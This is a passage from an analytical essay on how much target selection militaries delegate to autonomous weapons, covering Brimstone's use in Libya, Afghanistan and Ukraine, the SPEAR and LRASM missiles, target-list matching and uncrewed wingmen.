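Besides being restricted by the rules, the autonomous mode was poorly suited to Taliban targets. The original software looked for armoured vehicles and rejected cars, and the Taliban had no tank force. The aviation writer Lake, in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success*, lists what the later laser-guided version hit in Afghanistan: moving motorcycles, individual fighters in cover, and a pickup struck through the rear windscreen. An original Brimstone would probably have ignored all of these. The RAF therefore gave up little by withholding the autonomous mode, so Afghanistan is weak evidence that an air force would withhold it even at a real military disadvantage.

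According to Lake, the RAF requested a new weapon in 2007 under an urgent operational requirement, a fast-track purchase to fill a gap found in war. The weapon had to keep a person in control and hit fast-moving targets with little harm to anything nearby. MBDA converted missiles from the RAF's large stock of Brimstones. Its engineers fitted a small laser sensor behind a window in the nose, kept the radar and rewrote the software. They initially converted over 300 missiles, and these dual-mode missiles entered service in 2008. Development cost about £10 million.

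In dual mode, the laser settles which object to hit and the radar helps the missile to hit it:

1. A person in the aircraft or on the ground sees the target and points a laser at it.
2. The laser light scatters off the target, and the sensor in the missile's nose detects it and gives the direction of the spot.
3. The radar tracks objects in the same area, and the software matches the laser track to one of the radar tracks.
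4. The radar guides the missile onto that object in the last moments.

Shephard Media's *MBDA details Brimstone 2 programme achievements* gives MBDA's account of the matching and the final step in the Brimstone 2 tests. The first dual-mode missiles may have divided the work between laser and radar a little differently. The radar matters most against moving vehicles. A car at 70 mph covers about 16 m in half a second, so a laser spot that lags half a second behind falls on the road, while the radar track stays on the car.

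An operator can sometimes steer a purely laser-guided weapon away from a target by moving the laser spot. This may no longer work once Brimstone's radar has taken over, and MBDA has not published how late a crew can still divert the missile this way. Even after the radar takes over, the missile is flying towards a vehicle that a person chose.

The dual-mode missile first flew on operations on 18 December 2008, on a Tornado over Iraq, and the RAF first fired one in combat in June 2009. Crews could still select radar-only guidance from the cockpit, so the autonomous mode was available over Afghanistan and only the rules of engagement stopped them from using it.

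### Libya before September 2011

In March 2011 Britain joined an air campaign to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. Tornados soon fired Brimstones at armoured vehicles threatening the town of Ajdabiya, according to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF Tornados attack Libyan armoured vehicles* (2011). Brimstone was designed for such targets, but the crews used laser guidance. The ministry later confirmed that until mid-September the RAF had fired every Brimstone in combat singly and with laser guidance.

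In *RAF armourers ensure strike missions continue in Libya*, the ministry explained that the RAF used the dual-mode missile and a precise bomb, the Paveway IV, because Gaddafi's troops often took up positions in the streets of towns, among the civilians whom NATO was trying to protect. On 2 July, a Brimstone destroyed a T-55 tank sheltering in a narrow alley in a town in western Libya without damaging the buildings around it, according to a RAND Corporation study that MBDA quotes. The seeker could presumably have recognised a T-55, but the crew needed to hit that particular tank without hitting anything else.

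Laser guidance was also practical against small numbers of targets, because a crew attacking one or two tanks has time to mark each of them and gains little from a salvo. The early practice in Libya therefore can't show by itself whether the autonomous mode was kept off out of concern for civilians or simply for convenience.

The RAF fired 60 Brimstones in the first four weeks of the campaign. At one stage it had fewer than ten usable dual-mode missiles left, though radar-only missiles were plentiful. The ministry had ordered more dual-mode missiles in December 2010 and did so again on 11 August 2011, according to Army Recognition's *Operational success delivers further order for MBDA's dual mode Brimstone* (2011). The ministry gave a reason other than the shortage for what happened next.

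### The salvo near Sebha

The RAF first used the autonomous mode in combat near Sebha, a desert town about 400 miles south of Tripoli. Accounts differ on the details, but the ministry's release, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, published on Friday 16 September 2011, places the attack at dawn on Thursday, which was 15 September.

The crews probably fired 24 missiles rather than 22, though the release gives the number only as "some two-dozen". In Lake's account, which is the most detailed, one Tornado of IX Squadron fired six missiles, a second fired all twelve of its own, and the first then fired its remaining six. That makes 24, a full load for two aircraft. Lake says these were the original missiles, without the laser.

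Major General Nick Pope, the armed forces' spokesman, said NATO had found a large concentration of armoured vehicles and that the radar guided each missile to a separate target. Crews saw seven or eight vehicles on fire afterwards. Pope thought the missiles had probably destroyed or badly damaged others, because a warhead this precise can do so without starting a fire. At the time, the RAF was still assessing the damage, and no final count appears to be public.

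Much less is known about the vehicles' surroundings. The RAF sent the Tornados after reports that Gaddafi's troops at Sebha were shelling civilians, so there were people within range of the troops' guns. But artillery can fire from many kilometres away, and the ministry did not say how far the vehicles were from the nearest houses or whether the crews could see the vehicles before firing. Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, describes vehicles travelling in a convoy, but the ministry mentioned only a concentration, and its account does not show that they were moving.

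The general rules for the campaign fill part of the gap. The RAF historian Ritchie explains in *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011* that NATO's air operations centre had to clear nearly every strike in advance. Its staff confirmed what the target was, applied the rules of engagement and estimated the harm to civilians. If the centre followed this process at Sebha, people had identified the group of vehicles as hostile before launch, and the missiles only divided the vehicles among themselves. For this kind of attack, the estimate of civilian harm would have to cover all the ground that the seekers might search.

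Ritchie also notes that commanders in Libya often had far less information to act on than they would have had in Afghanistan, and that the two sides' ground forces looked alike. This means the RAF used the autonomous mode in the war where it generally knew less, though what it knew about this target may have made up for that. Ritchie describes Sebha as firmly under the regime's control early in the war. If that was still true in September, the seekers were less likely to detect rebel vehicles there than on the coast.

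### What the Libyan success rate covers

Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Dalton, then head of the RAF, said that between 98.3% and 98.7% of the Brimstones fired in Libya "did exactly what we expected". Most of those missiles were dual-mode and followed a laser spot, so the figure is mainly evidence about laser guidance, although people sometimes cite figures like this as evidence for the whole missile, including its autonomous mode.

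Defense Media Network reports that over 120 were fired in Libya. If the true total was close to that, Dalton's rate of 98.3% means two failures. His figure may include the Sebha salvo, in which case at most two of those 24 missiles failed. That would be an excellent result, but it is hard to check against seven or eight burning vehicles, because several missiles may have hit the same vehicle or hit vehicles that did not burn. If the figure leaves the salvo out, it is not evidence about the autonomous mode.

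"Success" also means something different in each mode. With the laser, it means hitting the one vehicle a person has chosen. In autonomous mode, a missile could hit a rebel tank, or a vehicle that another missile had already destroyed, and still have done what its designers expected. The RAND study's version of the claim, that almost 99% of the missiles hit their "intended targets", is ambiguous in the same way.

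MBDA later claimed a 98% success rate in over 300 combat shots. The 24 missiles fired at Sebha would be at most 8% of those shots.

### Iraq and Syria

The RAF's next campaign was against the Islamic State group. On 30 September 2014, in the campaign's first strikes in Iraq, a Tornado crew fired a Brimstone at an armed pickup truck. Britain extended the strikes to Syria in December 2015, and by March 2017 it had fired 97 Brimstones in Iraq and 73 in Syria.

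The RAF has not published which guidance mode its crews used for these shots. Laser guidance is much more likely, because a pickup is a poor match for a seeker that looks for armour and many of the targets were in or near towns. Janes also describes a Typhoon carrying Brimstones and a laser designation pod in this campaign, but this is only weak support because the aircraft also carried Paveway bombs, which can use the laser too. No public account describes a second salvo like the one at Sebha.

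### Ukraine

Britain began sending Brimstones to Ukraine in April 2022, starting with older stock. Brimstone 2 followed in November 2022, and Britain promised 600 more missiles in January 2023 and nearly 100 in July 2024. Ukraine had no aircraft suited to launching them, so its soldiers fired them from trucks. This shortened the missiles' range because they started without an aircraft's speed and height. Britain later developed a purpose-built launcher, the Wolfram, which carries eight missiles on a six-wheeled vehicle, and delivered several in 2023.

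Brimstone appears in discussions of autonomous weapons in this war mainly because of comments by Justin Bronk, which RUSI quoted from an article in The Telegraph. He called the missile the nearest thing in the conflict so far to a fully autonomous weapon because of the way it searches its target grid. He was describing what the first variant can do, and the article reports that experts believe this variant was delivered. Neither his comments nor the article establishes how Ukrainian soldiers fired any particular missile.

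If Ukraine received the original missiles, which had no laser guidance, and fired them from trucks at vehicles beyond the horizon, the missiles must have chosen their own targets, because nobody could have marked a vehicle for them. With dual-mode missiles or Brimstone 2, a soldier near the front or a drone could have marked the target with a laser, or the crew could have relied on the radar alone. Reports in May 2022 claimed that ground-launched Brimstones had destroyed two Russian tanks, but film of a missile striking a tank doesn't show whether a person or the missile chose the target.

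Some Brimstones have therefore probably chosen their own targets in Ukraine, but there is no confirmed case. A front line with many armoured vehicles and few civilians is also close to what the RAF had in mind when it ordered the missile. Bronk's ranking may no longer hold, because more drones there can now choose targets themselves when jammed. Britain supplied a missile with an autonomous mode, and any conditions it set on using that mode are not public.

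### Countries that bought the missile

Saudi Arabia bought about £10 million worth of Brimstones from RAF stock for its Tornados, and Qatar bought the missile for its Typhoons. Poland ordered 130 missiles in 2022 for a planned tank destroyer. Germany decided in 2024 to buy 3,266 Brimstone 3s for its Eurofighters. In 2025 Belgium ordered Brimstones for its MQ-9B drones, with delivery due in 2027.

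The German, Polish and Belgian governments do not appear to have publicly debated the autonomous mode when they bought the missile. They may consider the mode unremarkable, or they may intend to use the missile's laser guidance instead. The laser did more to sell the missile. Lake reported that the missile's success in Libya had attracted French and American interest, and he contrasted its small warhead and ability to hit moving vehicles with a French weapon that was nearly five times as heavy and ill-suited to towns.

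The Polish order is the most likely to bring back the original use. A tank destroyer would face columns of armour, and one design proposed in 2019 put 24 missiles on a single vehicle, as many as the two Tornados fired at Sebha. The Belgian order puts a missile that can choose its own target on an aircraft with no crew aboard, although people on the ground fly the MQ-9B and would fire the missile. MBDA says that in earlier tests on a remotely piloted aircraft, operators marked and tracked targets by hand over a satellite link.

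### How far the acceptance went

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced the Sebha attack the next day, explained that the radar had assigned the targets, and presented the attack as a first for a technique it already had. A government that thought a person must always choose each vehicle would be unlikely to do that. The announcement is the best evidence in the public record that states accept missiles which select their own targets.

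The attack was also unusual. The RAF had fired over 200 Brimstones in combat by March 2012, and it fired another 170 in Iraq and Syria by March 2017. Only 24 of these missiles, about one in fifteen, are publicly reported to have chosen their own targets, and all 24 were fired at Sebha on the same morning.

Target type alone doesn't explain this, because the RAF also used the laser against tanks at Ajdabiya and in the alley in July. At Sebha the vehicles were numerous and close together, NATO had already located them, and the regime had long held the region. Britain accepted the autonomous mode under those conditions but refused it in Afghanistan, where crews could tell almost nothing from a vehicle's shape about who was inside.

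## SPEAR and the step from any valid target to one chosen target

Laser guidance let RAF crews in Afghanistan hit the vehicle a person had chosen, but keeping a laser on a target is dangerous when the enemy has air defences. In 2005, when Brimstone was new and had no laser guidance, Britton and colleagues at QinetiQ were already looking for a way to hit one chosen vehicle from far away.

They suggested that rules of engagement would change the seeker's task from "engage a valid target" to "engage the nominated target", because commanders would use a weapon only if they were highly confident that it would do what they told it to.

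The new task is harder. In a column of ten tanks, a seeker that may attack any valid target can overlook nine and still succeed. A seeker that has to find one nominated tank fails if it overlooks that tank or leads the missile to another.

### Matching two lists

The QinetiQ method has four steps:

1. A targeting sensor, such as a radar on an aircraft, surveys the area. Software turns the picture into a list of objects, giving each one's position, its size and the uncertainty of each measurement. The list marks one object as the target and can mark others that the missile must avoid.
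2. The list goes to the missile, either before launch or during the flight.
3. When the missile arrives, its seeker scans the whole area and makes its own list in the same form.
4. Software on the missile compares the lists and calculates how likely each object it has detected is to be the nominated one. The missile attacks the likeliest.

Brimstone's engineers stored target signatures in the missile long before any attack, and extending the missile to small boats took years of data gathering. The QinetiQ method takes its description of a target from a recent picture of that target, so a new kind of target doesn't require new matching rules.

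The method also estimates the probability that the selected object is the nominated one. Rules of engagement can set a minimum for this probability. A commander might accept 95% in open desert but require 99% near a village.

This example is simplified, and all its numbers are invented. A radar aircraft has surveyed a straight road with three vehicles on it, and a person has nominated one of them, a missile launcher, as the target. Later, the seeker makes its own list of vehicles.

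| List | Object | Position along the road | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting sensor | Launcher (nominated) | 100 m | 8 m |
| Targeting sensor | Tank | 60 m | 7 m |
| Targeting sensor | Lorry | 120 m | 12 m |
| Seeker | Object 1 | 80 m | 7.5 m |
| Seeker | Object 2 | 120 m | 7.5 m |
| Seeker | Object 3 | 140 m | 11.5 m |

All three vehicles have driven 20 m up the road in the meantime, but the missile has no information about that. It only has an estimate of the typical error between the lists, which is 20 m for position and 1.5 m for length. For any pair of entries, the software calculates a mismatch score:

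s = (difference in position / 20)² + (difference in length / 1.5)²

For the launcher, s = (20/20)² + (0.5/1.5)² = 1.11 with either object 1 or object 2, because both objects are equally far from the launcher's listed position and have the same length. A seeker that compared each object only with the launcher's entry would have no basis for choosing between them.

The software can do better by pairing all three vehicles with objects at once. If object 1 is the launcher, then the tank has to be object 2 (or the lorry), and object 2 is a poor match because it is 60 m from where the tank was. Assuming normally distributed errors, the probability of each complete pairing is proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of its three scores.

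| Launcher | Tank | Lorry | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 2 | Object 1 | Object 3 | 3.3 | 98.2% |
| Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | 11.3 | 1.8% |
| Object 3 | Object 1 | Object 2 | 19.6 | 0.03% |

The other three pairings are too unlikely to matter. The missile attacks object 2, the launcher, if the rules require 95% confidence, but not if they require 99%.

The example assumes that both sensors detected every vehicle. If a barn hid object 2 from the seeker, object 1 would fit the launcher's entry and the tank's entry equally well, and the confidence would fall to about 50%. This is why Britton and colleagues wanted a seeker that almost never misses the nominated vehicle and reports few objects that aren't there.

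They tested the method on real radar images from a 35 GHz seeker that QinetiQ had developed with MBDA. The nominated target was an SA-8, a Soviet-designed air-defence vehicle, in a scene that also contained a T-72 tank, a Scud missile launcher, other vehicles and a line of trees. The software picked the SA-8 correctly, although it could measure a vehicle's size only to within 1 or 2 m. One scene shows that the method can work but not how often, and the researchers noted that performance depends on the scene and on the quality of the targeting information.

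The method also can't correct a bad nomination. If a person marks a bus because it looks like a launcher on the radar image, accurate matching will guide the missile to the bus.

### When the list goes out of date

A list of positions becomes less useful as vehicles move. A missile flying 100 km at 250 metres per second is in the air for 400 seconds, but a vehicle driving at 15 metres per second can go from the middle of a 2 km-wide search area to its edge in 67 seconds. To ensure the vehicle is still in the area when the missile arrives, its last reported position must be less than 67 seconds old.

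Surveying the area again and processing the picture also take time. If both steps take 30 seconds in total, the update has to reach the missile during its last 37 seconds of flight, when it is within about 9 km of the target. If the update arrives too late, the missile may not have room to turn or may already have flown past the target. Britton and colleagues therefore described the timing as critical.

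The list is short, so a slow data link can carry it. Sending the radar picture as well would help the seeker reject false detections, but would need a much faster link.

An old list also lowers the confidence figure. If the typical position error in the example above were 40 m instead of 20 m and nothing else changed, the probability of the correct pairing would fall from 98% to 73%.

If an enemy jams the link, the missile has only the last list it received. This may be enough against a parked launcher, since the matching takes place on board. Against a moving one, there are several possible outcomes:

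- **The target is still in the search area.** The seeker may find it, with less confidence.
- **The target has left and nothing similar is there.** The match is poor, and a missile with a minimum confidence setting doesn't attack.
- **The target has left and a similar vehicle has taken its place.** The match may look good, and the missile may hit the wrong vehicle.

Jamming also prevents the crew from calling the missile off. The designers have to decide in advance what a missile should do when it can't find its nominated target. It could destroy itself or attack any valid target nearby. If it attacked any valid target, it would behave like Brimstone in autonomous mode while nobody could stop it. The QinetiQ paper does not discuss jamming, and MBDA has not published what its newer missile does in this situation.

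### What SPEAR can do, and who picks its target

That newer missile is SPEAR, short for Selective Precision Effects at Range. According to Think Defence's *SPEAR Missile*, the name first belonged to a wider Ministry of Defence programme for accurate weapons that crews could retarget by data link. Capability 1 of the programme was the Paveway IV bomb, Capability 2 became the later versions of Brimstone, and Capability 3 is the missile now called SPEAR or SPEAR 3.

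SPEAR fits the approach of QinetiQ's researchers, who also treated the seeker as the last part of an information network. There is no public confirmation that MBDA used their matching method in the missile.

SPEAR is as wide as Brimstone, at 180 mm, but weighs nearly 100 kg and has a small jet engine. The ministry gave its range as more than 140 km in *£550-million F-35 missile contract signed* (2021), but more recent official figures are lower, at 100 km. CSIS estimates 120 to 140 km. The 100 km figure may be a cautious one for publication, and the real range will vary with the aircraft's height and speed at launch.

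SPEAR's seeker combines millimetre-wave radar with a laser sensor, as dual-mode Brimstone's does. Janes' *MBDA discloses development of SPEAR variants* describes it as a significant development of the Brimstone seeker, with better processing and a radar that forms images. The War Zone's *SPEAR Mini Cruise Missile Getting an Electronic Warfare Variant to Swarm With* also lists an infrared sensor, but the most recent specifications don't.

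MBDA's *SPEAR* (2023) lists three ways to use the missile:

- **Laser designation.** A person marks the target with a laser, as with dual-mode Brimstone.
- **Networked.** A two-way data link lets people send the missile updates, give it a different target or abort the attack. The original Brimstone allowed none of this.
- **Fire-and-forget.** MBDA does not specify whether the missile looks for one nominated object or for anything that fits a profile.

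The War Zone reports that SPEAR can pick out targets by itself once it reaches the area, or receive a target by data link. If so, SPEAR can do what Brimstone's autonomous mode does, but from much farther away. MBDA also advertises "operation under tight rules of engagement", but bases that claim on the missile's precision and low-collateral warhead, which don't affect who picks the target.

The ministry's *Cruise missile of the future completes firing* describes the first guided firing. A Typhoon released the missile over the Vidsel range in Sweden, with a telemetry unit in place of the warhead. SPEAR "autonomously navigated to the target via customisable routes", mapped the target area with its radar and used the radar images to engage the target. In this account, the missile's autonomy was in its navigation, and its target was chosen before launch. Mapping the area before attacking resembles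 the QinetiQ sequence. The ministry mentions only one target, so the trial probably didn't test whether the seeker could distinguish it from similar objects.

MBDA has been clearer about Orchestrike, software that will let several SPEARs cooperate in flight. In Aviation Week's *Spear 3 Missile Will Be MBDA's First Collaborative Orchestrike Weapon* (2024), the company explained that people plan the mission with a list of targets scored by priority. If the missiles heading for the most important target are lost, the software redirects others from less important targets. It can also reroute missiles around air defences and make them arrive together. MBDA states that the software will not seek new targets and will stay within what the operator has entered.

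The software still makes some choices. Suppose a crew ranks an air-defence radar first and a launcher second, and fires one missile at each. If the defenders shoot down the missile heading for the radar, Orchestrike redirects the other missile to the radar, and the launcher survives. A person chose and ranked both targets, but the software dropped one of them during the flight. This is a narrower choice than the one the Brimstones made near Sebha, where the missiles divided up vehicles that nobody had chosen individually.

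In a press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), MBDA says that Orchestrike keeps "a human operator in the loop" and refers to a pilot controlling the missiles from the launch aircraft. It is unclear whether the pilot would have to approve each change of target or could only step in to stop one. In July 2024, MBDA was still demonstrating the system with simulations and real data-link hardware. *Farnborough 2024* (Scott, 2024) reports that the missiles will share data with each other, the aircraft and third parties, so an enemy would have several links to jam.

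### SPEAR's status in 2026

SPEAR is not in service. The ministry awarded MBDA a £411 million development contract in March 2016 and the £550 million contract, which also covers manufacture, in January 2021. CSIS once gave the mid-2020s as its in-service date. In *Cruise Missiles*, Pollard (2025) told Parliament in December 2025 that the programme was under review and that a review note planned for early 2026 would determine when SPEAR reached initial service. No new date appears to be public.

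SPEAR first flew on an F-35B, the stealth fighter that Britain operates from its aircraft carriers, in early 2026. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported in May that a Royal Navy test pilot had flown with four inert missiles from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. The aim was to gather data on the conditions the missiles are exposed to while the aircraft carries them. The next steps are tests with the aircraft's mission systems and trial releases of the missiles.

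According to *Farnborough 2026* (Barton, 2026), MBDA announced in July that low-rate production of SPEAR would begin in 2026. The company hoped to have the missile certified by the end of the year for integration onto British F-35Bs, so that full testing could start. It also agreed with General Atomics to fit SPEAR to two uncrewed aircraft. A jamming version, SPEAR-EW, is in development.

The F-35, SPEAR's main aircraft, will not be ready for the missile for some time. According to Airforce Technology, SPEAR depends on two F-35 upgrades, Technology Refresh 3 and Block 4, for processing power, data links and software. Block 4 was due in 2026 at a cost of $10.6 billion, but that has risen to $16.5 billion and the work may not be finished until the early 2030s. Digi24's *Cel mai avansat avion de vânătoare din Armata SUA și NATO* reports a $74.2 million contract to fit British and Italian weapons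 to the F-35 as part of Block 4, with work running until December 2032. The contract doesn't list the weapons, but SPEAR is very likely among them.

These upgrades affect who picks the target because they let SPEAR work as part of a network. Without a full network, a crew would have to rely more on what it loaded before launch.

### One missile test, two accounts

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is an American cruise missile that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed with Lockheed Martin. On 27 August 2013, a B-1 bomber released a prototype over a test range off California, and the missile hit an uncrewed ship.

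In the New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, Markoff (2014) reported that the missile cut communication with its operators halfway and then, "without human oversight", selected which of three ships to attack, which sounds like a weapon choosing its own target.

DARPA's programme manager, Artie Mabbett, gave a different account in Defense Media Network's *LRASM Long Range Maritime Strike for Air Sea Battle*. He said the missile detected all the targets and engaged only the one his team had told it to. The three ships were moving targets, each 260 feet long, with stacked containers to make them look like escort vessels and transmitters that imitated enemy radars. The missile detected them from their transmissions, identified the assigned ship, locked on with an infrared seeker and struck within several feet of the planned point, just below the bridge.

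The official releases support this account. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) reports that the missile followed a planned route, switched to autonomous guidance about halfway, and hit the desired part of the ship. A fighter followed the missile throughout, but DARPA does not say whether the fighter's crew could have stopped the attack. Lockheed Martin (2013) wrote that the missile "positively identified" the target and that LRASM uses its sensors and data link to destroy specific targets within a group of ships.

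Both accounts fit the same events. After the switch, software determined which of the three ships to steer towards without human approval, but people had already decided which ship was the correct target. Mabbett's account tells us more about who chose the target, and Markoff's tells us more about who could intervene after the switch.

The form of the assignment is still unclear. DARPA and Lockheed declined to explain how the missile decides on targets because the information is classified, according to the full version of Markoff's story, published in Gulf News as *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*. The team may have loaded a description of one particular ship, or of a type of ship that only one of the three resembled. Either description would have led to the same result in the test, but in a real fleet with two ships of that type, a missile given only the type would have to choose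 between them. Defense Media Network says that LRASM can recognise types of ship and potentially individual hulls, so either is possible.

In its next test, in November 2013, the missile received targeting updates in flight over its data link, according to Lockheed Martin (2013). It can also work with less outside help, and DARPA wanted it to depend less on data links and satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam.

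### Why a better seeker can leave less choice to the machine

Older anti-ship missiles had simpler seekers but left more of the target selection to the missile. Harpoon, which the US Navy has used since 1977, relied on radar alone. In 1988, the Navy test-fired one without a warhead, and it hit an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the range instead of the intended target. The missile struck the ship's bridge and killed a crew member. The seeker could not tell the two vessels apart, so which one it hit depended on which one it found.

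A seeker that can tell ships apart allows the missile to hit the one a person chose. The number of objects that would satisfy a crew's instructions is therefore a better measure of how much the crew leaves to the missile than the complexity of the missile's software. Near Sebha, any armoured vehicle in the search area would have satisfied them. In the 2013 LRASM test, probably only one of the three ships would have, even though LRASM's processing is much more advanced than the original Brimstone's. A crew that gives SPEAR a nominated target leaves less to the missile than the Tornado crews did in Libya, so this use of SPEAR would be a weaker precedent for a wingman that picks its own targets.

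A commander might also give looser instructions to a missile that recognises ships reliably, such as to look for any warship of a certain class. Mabbett said LRASM could find and engage targets "without depending on lots of a priori knowledge", which would be useful to a commander who knows only roughly where an enemy fleet is. Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns for limits on such weapons, objected that the missile would be operating autonomously while it searched. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, thought it was "valid to ask if this crosses the line", although the Pentagon classed LRASM as semi-autonomous.

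Scharre compared two DARPA projects in *Army of None*. In a video about LRASM, a person identifies the specific target before launch. In a video about CODE, a project on cooperating uncrewed aircraft, two teams of aircraft head for a missile site that a person has chosen. Then an unexpected high-priority target appears, and one team diverts to attack it without asking permission, while a human supervisor watches. MBDA says that Orchestrike will not do this. But the difference between redirecting a missile to another target on the list and adding a new target to the list lies mostly in software, which can change after delivery. BAE Systems has already improved the radio-frequency sensor it makes for LRASM through a software update alone (Naval Today, *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM*, 2026).

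## Where a munition ends and an expendable aircraft begins

SPEAR has wings and a jet engine, and people can give it a new target or abort its attack during the flight. Small uncrewed aircraft allow the same control, and some of them also destroy themselves on the target. When the Royal Navy (2026) announced in July that it had launched a weapon called Nyan from an experimental ship, it described the same object as a "strike-capable drone" and a "One Way Effector". (An effector is military jargon for anything that produces an effect on an enemy.)

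A state that accepts missiles choosing their own targets can still refuse to let uncrewed wingmen do so if the two differ in kind. If they differ only by degree, the state has to decide how far its acceptance goes.

### Five differences and their exceptions

Returning from a flight normally distinguishes an aircraft from a missile, but some designs have features of both. Anduril, which builds the YFQ-44A wingman, also makes Roadrunner-M, a jet-powered interceptor with a warhead. If it finds no target, it flies home, lands upright and can fly again. DARPA's Gremlins programme worked on small aircraft that a transport plane releases like missiles and later catches in flight. A C-130 caught one in October 2021.

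Flight time separates Brimstone from a wingman on patrol. Brimstone flies for less than half a minute in the earlier example, and loitering munitions fall between the two. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1990s, flies over an area, listens for radar transmissions and dives into the transmitter. In *Army of None*, Scharre says it can stay up for more than two and a half hours and cover 500 km of ground. If it could detect radars up to 5 km either side of its path (an assumed figure), it could search 5,000 square kilometres in one flight. A Brimstone searching a strip 2 km long and 300 m wide covers 0.6 square kilometres. But Harpy looks for a much rarer kind of object, so the larger area may contain fewer valid targets.

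People can give new tasks in flight to aircraft and to some munitions. In an American test in 2021, unpowered glide bombs received a new target from a ground station. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its data link can't receive new orders.

Carrying separate weapons does not reliably distinguish an aircraft from a munition, though it seems to be the clearest sign. The American CBU-97 cluster bomb releases ten submunitions, each of which throws out four warheads. Each warhead has its own sensor and fires if it detects a vehicle. In 2003 American bombers dropped a guided version on Iraqi armour. The RAF's StormShroud is an uncrewed aircraft, yet it carries a radar jammer and no weapons.

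The CBU-97 is also an exception to the rule that a munition makes one attack, because one bomb can make up to forty. The number of attacks that follow from one human decision matters more for target selection. A crew that fires twelve Brimstones in an area attack makes one decision for twelve strikes, whereas a wingman with two missiles makes one strike per decision if a person approves each shot.

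| System | Comes back | Time in flight | New task in flight | Separate weapons | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, original version | No | Under 30 seconds in the earlier example | No | No | One |
| SPEAR | No | About 7 minutes for 100 km at an assumed 250 metres per second | Yes, by data link | No | One |
| SPEAR-EW | No | Not public | Probably, as with SPEAR | No, it carries a jammer | None with a warhead, but it may jam several radars |
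| Harpy | No | Over 2.5 hours | No | No, the warhead is built in | One |
| Expendable remote carrier | Usually not | Depends on the design | Planned | Depends on the design | None, one or several |
| Gambit 6 | Yes | Not public, probably hours | Yes | Yes, in an internal bay | One for each missile, on every sortie |

The word "munition" fits SPEAR-EW badly. MBDA and the electronics company Leonardo are replacing the warhead in SPEAR's airframe with a jammer. The jammer records an enemy radar's pulses and sends back delayed copies, which make false aircraft appear on the radar. SPEAR-EW flies one way, like a missile, but it does a job that crewed aircraft also do. If its software picked the wrong radar to jam, the mistake would usually do much less harm than a missile hitting the wrong vehicle.

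### Remote carriers and the RAF's three tiers

European companies have proposed aircraft that could fit almost anywhere in the table. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a French, German and Spanish plan for a new fighter, remote carriers to fly with it, and a "combat cloud" network to connect them.

From 2019 MBDA proposed expendable remote carriers for the Franco-German-Spanish Future Combat Air System. These would be small and hard to detect on radar, and a fighter, a transport aircraft or a ship could launch them. They would fly ahead of the crewed fighters to find, jam or strike air defences. A remote carrier with a warhead is very close to MBDA's SPEAR missile, while one with only a camera is closer to a reconnaissance drone.

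Airbus proposed remote carriers in a wider range of sizes and wanted to launch many of them from its A400M transport plane, which it said could carry up to 50 small ones or 12 heavy ones. In a 2022 trial, an A400M released a target drone standing in for a remote carrier, much as a plane would release a missile. The crew then handed control to an operator on the ground, who landed the drone like an aircraft.

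The RAF sorts its planned uncrewed aircraft by how much it minds losing them. Neumann (2024), in *UK disposable frontline drones set for 2025 deployment*, tied the scheme to lessons from Project Mosquito, a British wingman cancelled in 2022. The RAF's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* sets out three tiers:

- **Tier 1, disposable:** aircraft that fly "one or very few missions".
- **Tier 2, attritable:** aircraft that the RAF expects to survive a mission, though it can accept losses.
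- **Tier 3, survivable:** aircraft so valuable that losing them would significantly affect how the RAF fights.

Brimstone flies one mission, so it fits the wording of Tier 1, although nobody calls it an aircraft. The tiers are a guide to cost and risk and don't limit what an aircraft may do on its own. A Tier 1 aircraft might choose its own targets while a Tier 3 aircraft needed a person's approval, or the other way round.

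*Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited body in Germany, instead defines such aircraft as systems that team with human crews and have "mission-level autonomy", whatever their airframe. The original Brimstone would fall outside this definition because it can't cooperate with anyone after launch. Several SPEARs linked by the Orchestrike software might come close to meeting it.

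### Where the European programmes stand

France and Germany abandoned their joint FCAS fighter in June 2026, on the eve of the Berlin air show, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026). It isn't clear what will happen to its remote carriers. Airbus was responsible for the carriers and the combat cloud, while Dassault led work on the fighter. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* (2026) reports that the companies fell out over who controlled the work and the intellectual property. In July President Macron confirmed that work on the joint aircraft and engine had stopped and that work on other parts, including the combat cloud, would continue.

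Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing FCAS contracts end in 2026 and that the German and Spanish companies have asked for more money to preserve the technology. France plans to fly uncrewed combat aircraft with an upgraded Rafale and to start developing its own new fighter in 2029, according to Defence24's *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor* (2026).

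Germany expects to choose between two options in the first quarter of 2027. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said on 30 November 2026 that one of them was the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a British, Italian and Japanese project to bring a fighter into service from 2035 (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program*). In July the three countries awarded a £4.6 billion development contract (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). The fighter should be able to direct uncrewed aircraft (Airforce Technology, *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*).

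Britain won't wait for GCAP before it buys wingmen. The RAF says StormShroud is in operational service, supporting Typhoon and F-35B pilots by blinding enemy radars. But Airforce Technology's *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?* says StormShroud can't keep up with jets. It also doubts that the drone's jet-powered successor will reach service, because governments have cancelled so many British uncrewed aircraft.

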